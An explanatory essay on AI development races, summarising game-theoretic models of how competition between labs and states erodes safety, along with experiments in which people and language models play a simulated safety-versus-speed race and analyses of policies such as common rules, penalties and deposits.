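People can race even when winning would not benefit them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing does not make the event a chess tournament. Similarly, several cities might each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. This matters because developers use the race to justify putting other people in danger. That excuse requires speed to be in the developers' interest, and the fact that everyone is hurrying does not show that it is.

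*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. It starts from two premises held by those who favour racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have reason to attack the data centres before the work was done. The United States could avoid this if China did not grasp what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work at such a scale. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Chinese espionage would erase the American lead if it succeeded and give China more reason to attack if it failed.

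The same premises make loss of control more likely. Rivals would copy or sabotage a slow advance, so only a very quick one could put one country ahead of all others combined. But a quick advance leaves little time to check that each new system is under control. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* similarly criticizes people who dismiss alignment because AI is just another technology but refuse to wait for it because there is a race to win, since nobody needs to race if AI is just another technology. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence would be a risk to the winning country, because the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

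They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. These are the payoffs to one state in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State builds | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. The state then gets 10p on average if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it builds. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. On these numbers, even fairly weak assurances would be enough to stop the race.

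The numbers are only illustrative, though, and the conclusion depends on the 2. Katzke and Futerman set it so low because they think building superintelligence alone would probably end in war, loss of control or tyranny. A government that trusted its engineers might put it at 12. Building would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the two states would face the same problem as the two firms in the patent race. The argument also does not apply to someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage.

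Aschenbrenner objects that a treaty would not last. Cheating on the nuclear treaties of the 1980s would have gained little, because each side kept thousands of warheads, but a country that secretly restarted its AI programme might be unbeatable within months. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project, because it would need the very largest data centres and would be separate from the rest of the economy. By late 2026 that separation is hard to find, because the most capable public models are commercial products and a superintelligence could be developed in the same data centres. Katzke and Futerman grant that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

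One example shows why a government might build superintelligence even if it took the danger seriously. The government in the example thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its own project will escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds because that halves what it sees as the chance of the worst outcome.

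Holding back would be safer for everyone else if China's project also had a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It would leave a 2 percent chance of that disaster (10 percent of the 20 percent chance that China builds), while building would raise it to 10 percent. Even a government that cared only about its own survival would do better to hold back if a common rule brought the chance of China building below 10 percent.

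## Why a race rewards cutting safety

The government in the last example treated a 10 percent chance of losing control as fixed, but developers can influence how dangerous their own systems are. They can test a system for longer or give up a promising method they do not understand. Both take time, and a rival may do neither. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety a team will give up to finish first.

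### How a careless team can win

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

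Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and picks a safety level of 0.6, while another has a capability of 0.5 and picks 0.3. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.2. The less capable team wins, and its AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1. That lets the worst possible team match the best if μ is 1, but closes only a tenth of the gap between them if μ is 10.

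Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival building safe AI first. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster, like the government that regarded Chinese dominance as no better than extinction.

### How much safety the teams give up

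In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. AI researchers are partly in this position, because they know what staff and computers they have but not how hard the problem is. The n teams have no reason to choose differently, so in equilibrium they all pick the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se by winning in a rival's place. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes its AI more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

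In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's precautions matter to it only when it wins. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by being careless, while a small cut in safety is just as likely as before to turn a loss into a win.

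This can happen without any team making a reckless decision. Suppose two teams both start from complete safety. One of them does best by lowering its safety level to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent and its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. The other team's best reply is 0.70, the reply to that is 0.62, then 0.57, and the steps shrink as the two approach 0.5. At that level, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it was at the start. Like the two firms in the patent race, both teams would be better off if neither had tried to get ahead.

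A promise could help if the rival believed it. If one of the two teams bound itself to complete safety, the other would choose a safety level of 0.82 instead of 0.5. The cautious team would win only a third of the time, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, and the chance of disaster would drop from 50 percent to about 12 percent. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors also slow down in a 2026 model of AI companies when one company credibly commits to caution. Such a commitment is hard to make credible because the cautious team would gain by breaking its word once its rival had become more careful.

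Reducing enmity also increases safety. If e is 0.5 instead of 1, two teams choose complete safety, and five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. Merging would also reduce the number of competitors.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's, its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams with μ and e both equal to 1, this is half the team's capability. The strongest possible team picks 0.5, the same level as a team with no information about capabilities, and every other team picks less. A weak team knows it will probably lose, so it has little reason to make a victory safer. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the chance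 of disaster is 67 percent.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, which makes Δ/e the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. A larger lead allows more safety. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the leader's safety level is only 0.2.

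The table gives the chance of disaster that these formulas imply.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameters. When skill matters a lot, as in the bottom row, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If capabilities are public, even two strong teams take risks when they are closely matched, which happens more often than both being weak. When each team knows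 only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

This apparent argument for secrecy depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-country version of the model and uses "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead matters. A country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins half the time at a decisiveness of 0, about 65 percent of the time at 6 and 99 percent of the time at 50.

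When luck matters enough in a race, public information about countries' capabilities is safer than private information. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close gain little from a small cut in safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness, which rises as luck matters less, exceeds about 6. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one. Much of today's AI does this, but nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

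They also give historical examples. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite programme that he had been content to run slowly. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, and other cases are evidence against it. For example, the Americans would have had less reason to rush the atomic bomb if they had known how little Germany was doing.

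In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised by Gan, two firms choose how fast to advance, and secrecy about their capabilities makes it harder for them to sustain a shared slower pace. These models therefore don't support a single disclosure rule for AI companies. Which rule a government should choose depends on how close the companies are and whether it wants them to reach an agreement.

### What the model leaves out

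Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, so it cannot reward a rival for caution or retaliate against one that breaks an agreement. A real race lasts for years. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a longer contest in which the leader shares some discoveries if the country behind gives up a dangerous line of research. Neither side needs a court to enforce this bargain, but when the prize is large, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small.

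In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' experiments are dangerous too, countries have less reason to take precautions, because each country's precautions slow only that country while others share the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive a formula for this case. With two countries, μ and enmity both set to 1, and no luck, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when both countries' precautions count equally. Gan's model goes further and treats every company's work as a shared hazard.

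The model also takes each team's resources as fixed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed. Giving each company more resources makes a disaster less likely when there are few companies, but more likely when there are many. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part gives them a chance to win.

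The model also assumes that teams know how dangerous their choices are. In practice developers disagree about the risks, and an overconfident team could take far more risk than it meant to. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it counts a disaster only as a loss to the teams. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts. The 50 percent figure for two teams comes from setting μ and enmity to 1, and doubling μ would reduce it to zero. The model does show that sensible teams can end up with less safety than any of them wants.

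### The race as a game for people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them to play a race for money. Each player acted for a company seeking "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

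In each round, the players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

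Choosing Unsafe exposed the winner to the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance. Losers faced no such risk. The table gives a player's average earnings, in units, over a race of the expected length.

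| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent they do far worse, but a player can still profit by choosing Unsafe just once. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns about 99 units on average.

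The researchers analysed 338 players in 172 pairs. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the 90 percent group would play more safely than the 60 percent group, but it did not. A player's choice in a separate gambling task also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

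The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people played. This group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, but the comparison is imperfect. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, although nationality did not significantly predict players' choices.

After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it in the next round more than doubled. This was the clearest pattern in the results, though the study was not designed to test it. It fits the 2013 model, in which safety declines step by step as each team responds to the other's latest cut.

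The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was narrowly statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was, if anything, reversed.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every player had a rival. The unsafe option paid more in each round, so people might have chosen it often even when playing alone. Comparing the same choices with and without a rival would be more informative.

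A company is also very different from a person playing for £2. It has lawyers, a board and customers, and it may spend months on a decision that players made in under two minutes. The rules leave out the shared hazard too. Losing control of a superintelligence would affect everyone, including the companies that came second, but a winner's setback in the game did not hurt the loser. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player with an unsafe rival could even do well by deliberately staying half a step behind and letting the rival take the risk.

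### The race as a game for language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 records of play from each of seven AI models with 340 human records of the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for three Google models.

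Behaviour can differ even when averages are similar. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. The rates below are for the five other models, with 20 players in each group.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
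| 60% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models played more carefully as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no consistent response to it. People varied much more than any single model. A program sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. The human players showed all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

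Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2 percent of the time with three players, 26.8 percent with four and 21.9 percent with five. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 percent. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, whereas in the 2013 model danger does rise steadily when no team knows any team's capability. But this was not a fair test of that prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs. When everyone chose Safe, each player gained a third of a unit per round in three-player races but lost a fifth of a unit in five-player races.

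It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. They report this test only for Qwen, and the seven models in the main comparison may do better.

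Changing the instructions to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the rates depend so heavily on wording, they are a poor measure of how much a model prioritizes safety, and even weaker evidence about the company that built it.

### When safety pays

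Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, but they generally do not compete by skipping safety trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, attribute this mainly to how much a dangerous drug costs its maker. Regulators can fine the company, patients can sue it, and buyers can go elsewhere. Investors share the losses, so they also have reason to object. The researchers argue that the same forces act on AI companies but are weaker.

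A small change to the 2013 model shows how strong such forces would have to be. Suppose the team that causes a disaster pays a penalty of L on top of losing the prize, which is worth 1. If μ and enmity are both 1, the earlier derivation then gives a safety level of 1/n + L/(1 + L). For n teams to choose complete safety, the penalty must be at least n − 1 times the prize. With two teams it must at least equal the prize, and with five it must be at least four times as large.

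Penalties on that scale are realistic for many ordinary products. If a company launches a chatbot a month early and it leaks customers' files, the lost business and lawsuits could easily cost more than the extra month earned. Safety testing can also help sell the product, because a business that wants to hand work to an AI system needs it to be reliable. But the prize in a race to superintelligence could be worth more than the company, in which case no court could collect a penalty several times the value of the prize.

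The argument also holds only if customers know which products are safe. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but the first failure might be a catastrophe. The companies may not know whether their products are safe either, since they cannot fully explain what their own models do.

Even well-informed customers may not care about harm to other people. When a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the software's errors harm the defendants. Microsoft gave a similar reason for asking for regulation of facial recognition in 2018. Safeguards against misuse cost money, and a company has little financial reason to add them if it is not legally responsible for what its customers do.

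A company also bears only part of the loss from a very large harm, because it can lose only what it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million, so any gain above that would make the risk worth taking for the company.

Market pressure also takes time, because customers have to notice a problem, complain and leave before the company is affected. If AI suddenly made many years' worth of progress, the leading company might overpower its competitors before any of that happened.

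On the other hand, coming first may be worth less than racers think. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that the advantages of entering a market late often outweigh those of entering early. If the same is true of AI, developers have less reason to cut safety. They describe their own analysis as covering the more pessimistic case, where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

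*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also accepts that safe AI may be somewhat profitable, but warns that fierce competition can distort how a company weighs costs and benefits. Both papers recommend that companies cooperate on safety while competing in other ways. As in the trust dilemma between two states, a company benefits from caution if its rival is likely enough to be careful too. When customers pay more for safe products, or companies are fined for unsafe ones, the rival's caution doesn't need to be as likely. Evidence that the rival is keeping its word raises the company's estimate of that likelihood.

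Another way to change the payoffs is to make losing the race less bad. OpenAI promises in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival's project qualified.

Other industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose penalties.

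## When one racer's accident would destroy everyone

A meltdown at one nuclear plant would hurt every nuclear operator, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. Losing control of a superintelligence could destroy the developer, its rivals and everyone else. Economists and philosophers who have modelled this danger disagree about whether it would slow all the developers down, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much of the danger one developer can remove by holding back alone.

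### What a month of delay is worth

Gan follows several AI labs through a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among safety research, services for customers and capability research, which makes its models stronger. At full speed, labs put half of their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Better models speed up the research, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months.

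Throughout the race, each lab might lose control of its AI. Gan measures this danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent because it can happen only once. Some of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both kinds. In Gan's numbers, a year of it cuts the hazard from every later model by almost two thirds.

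A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level running a dangerous model. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in total hazard from one more month of delay. When labs race at full speed, the knowledge gained in an extra month removes 10.8 percentage points of hazard and the longer exposure adds 2.6, so V is a little over 8 percentage points. V falls as labs slow down, because they have already removed most of the hazard.

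The case for delay depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. If the labs learned nothing, V would be negative, and waiting would only prolong the exposure. Gan sets the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI, and is its judgment of what strict safety assessments could achieve. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research would help.

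### Why a racing lab turns the month down

Suppose there are three equal labs. If no catastrophe happens, each ends up with a business worth $100 billion, and one of them also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth $300 billion. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing. Without a catastrophe, each lab's expected payoff is $200 billion, which is $100 billion from its own business plus a one-in-three chance of the $300 billion prize.

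A month's delay costs a lab in two ways. The lab receives its money later, which lowers the value by the monthly discount rate, r, of 0.25 percent. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Gan assumes that each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. When three labs are level, falling a month behind lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That loss is worth $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of what the lab expected to have, which brings the total cost of the delay to 2.75 percent.

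The lab gets less than V in return, because the other two carry on. Its delay reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard. It accepts the month only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V has to be at least 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. For any number of labs, N, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here π is the prize's share of everything at stake, which in the example is $300 billion out of $600 billion, or 0.5.

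A common rule delays every lab at once. Nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, and the labs together get the full benefit of the month. Only discounting counts against it, so the condition becomes

V ≥ r

Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month if it lowered the hazard by 0.25 percent. A racing lab would require a reduction 33 times as large. Part of the difference comes from the hazard externality, since each lab ignores the danger its research creates for the others. The rest comes from the contest for the prize. The table shows the outcomes for three labs with both forces, with only one of them, and with neither.

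| | V needed to accept a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

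These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, so the model is not evidence that labs will race this fast. It shows why they might, and how much difference a common rule would make if they did.

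Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule, but only 39 percent of the original gap if the labs have already started counting all of their own hazard. Gan's average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the undercounting of hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times the weight it would otherwise have.

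The common rule in the last row is close to a complete halt. Labs that put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research still finish in 69 months only because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months. By the end, it is almost 3,000 times larger. It is hard to see who would pay for that growth when progress had nearly stopped. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the finish by no more than a year. Under that rule, labs put 7.7 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, which is far below 75 percent but also far above 6 percent.

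The results also change if the danger is smaller. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing lab demands 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the figure under the common rule. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, and the hazard externality now explains more of the gap than the contest does. Below about 12 percent, the explanation fails because discounting and the hazard externality would push the labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. AI researchers surveyed put the danger at 5 to 10 percent, although their estimates are not limited to a full-speed takeoff.

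### Extra rivals and lone restraint

With two labs in Gan's model, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four labs, each goes as fast as it can, and the chance rises to 81 percent. The labs speed up because each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller part of the total hazard.

This calculation assumes that three labs working at a given speed are no more dangerous in total than two. If each lab instead adds its own danger, each may do less research when there are more labs. Total danger still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan tries, from one lab to five. Each of Gan's labs has its own computing power, so the increase does not come from dividing a fixed pool of resources, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

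Gan also considers what happens if only one of the three labs adopts the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require, and the other two respond as they like. The other two slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes directly from the careful lab, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had not slowed at all.

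The careful lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff is about a fifth lower than in the original race, even though everyone is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles. Under a common rule, each of the three would get more than three times what it gets by racing.

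Milder restraint is no more efficient. The chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent if one lab cuts its research share to 10 percent, and to 52 percent if all three do. Rivals do not always slow down in response. When the race is nearly even, whether they slow down or speed up depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business, and Gan's main example lies exactly on the boundary. An agreement without enforcement would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again while the others kept to it.

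### Publishing everything and spending more on safety

Open publication could slow the race without any limit on speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, and a lab that did more research would help its rivals as much as itself. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because a lab's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each lab would then weigh the full hazard against discounting, as a common rule does, and the average research share would fall to 0.06 percent.

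Real publication is slower and less complete than the model assumes. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and it can keep its most valuable work private. Foreign rivals could read the findings without publishing their own. Gan also assumes the danger is misalignment, so the model leaves out people who would deliberately use published research to cause harm. The result is more useful as an explanation of what drives the race than as a policy.

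More productive safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, but the labs cancel part of the gain by racing faster. Suppose safety research became 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with less danger left, each month of delay would remove less of it, so the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, from 25 percent to a doubling, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

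Requiring labs to devote more computing power to safety has a similar effect. If every lab uses 25 percent of it for safety instead of 5, capability research takes all of the remaining 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to lower the danger without slowing the race.

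The last two results rely quite heavily on Gan's assumptions. The labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they have no reason to reserve computing power for them. A real lab that put three quarters of its computing power into capability research and a quarter into safety would have none left to run the products it sells. Each lab in the model also chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot change it after seeing what its rivals do.

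### The suicide region

In Gan's model, a larger danger makes a month of delay more valuable. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the danger makes no difference to whether states race. Two states are close to finishing AGI. The first to deploy it pays a cost, I, and takes the whole prize, A, if the system turns out to be safe. If it does not, both states suffer a loss of D. With q as the chance that the system is safe, the expected payoffs are

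First to deploy: qA − (1 − q)D − I

Second: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from a disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever qA is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs each state 300. A state would rather go first if the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 320. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose. If the cost of a disaster doubles to 600, the top of the range rises to 620 while the bottom stays at 20. A worse disaster therefore creates more situations in which states deploy at an expected loss.

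Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not strike first can expect peace to continue. The damage from a nuclear war lowers only the payoff from attacking, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

The race gets worse if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival, which cannot be true of both. Suppose a state gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. With D at 300, going first has an extra value of 30, because it replaces the rival's system with one the state thinks is safer. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra value the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the people most afraid of a disaster may be in the greatest hurry to go first.

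Tan also expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race, since it would mainly change beliefs about D. Only a change in the payoffs would help. For example, a developer could be required to hand over a large deposit before deployment and lose it if independent inspectors have not certified the system. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice D, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against the end of the world. A smaller deposit would still make states wait for a larger prize. Sharing the prize also works, but in the example above the second state would need 48 percent of it.

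These conclusions depend on what happens to a state that waits. In Tan's second line, the rival has already deployed a system exactly as dangerous as the first state's would have been, so waiting removes no danger. If the rival might wait too, both states could avoid the disaster, and D would matter again. Tan grants that a RAND Corporation model gives this more hopeful result for states that have not started racing, but argues that once they have, each must expect the other to keep racing.

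That may be true in the last weeks of a race, but it is less convincing before then. Tan assumes that more time spent on safety research makes a safe system more likely, but compares the two payoffs at a single moment, which leaves out the benefit of both states waiting another year. Tan also acknowledges that a state could stop worrying about losing if monitoring could verify that its rival was years away from finishing. The same monitoring could set off a sprint if it showed that the rival was nearly done.

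### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that builds superintelligence safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe gives both states −C. If W and C are both 1, defeat is halfway between victory and catastrophe.

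A state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses has none. Racing also makes a state more likely to win if its rival pauses, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is. In their main case, Roussel and colleagues assume low uncertainty, and racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when the two states are equally capable.

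The first column below uses that case, with W and C both at 1, and each of the other columns changes one number. The third column raises the believed chance of catastrophe from 15 to 25 percent but leaves the speed gained by racing unchanged, although Roussel and colleagues' formula would increase that speed too. Each entry is one state's expected payoff.

| | Starting case | Winner's advantage falls to 0.7 | Believed risk rises to 25% | Cost of catastrophe rises to 10 |
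|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| State races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.41 | −0.53 |
| State pauses, rival races | 0.06 | 0.27 | −0.02 | −1.04 |
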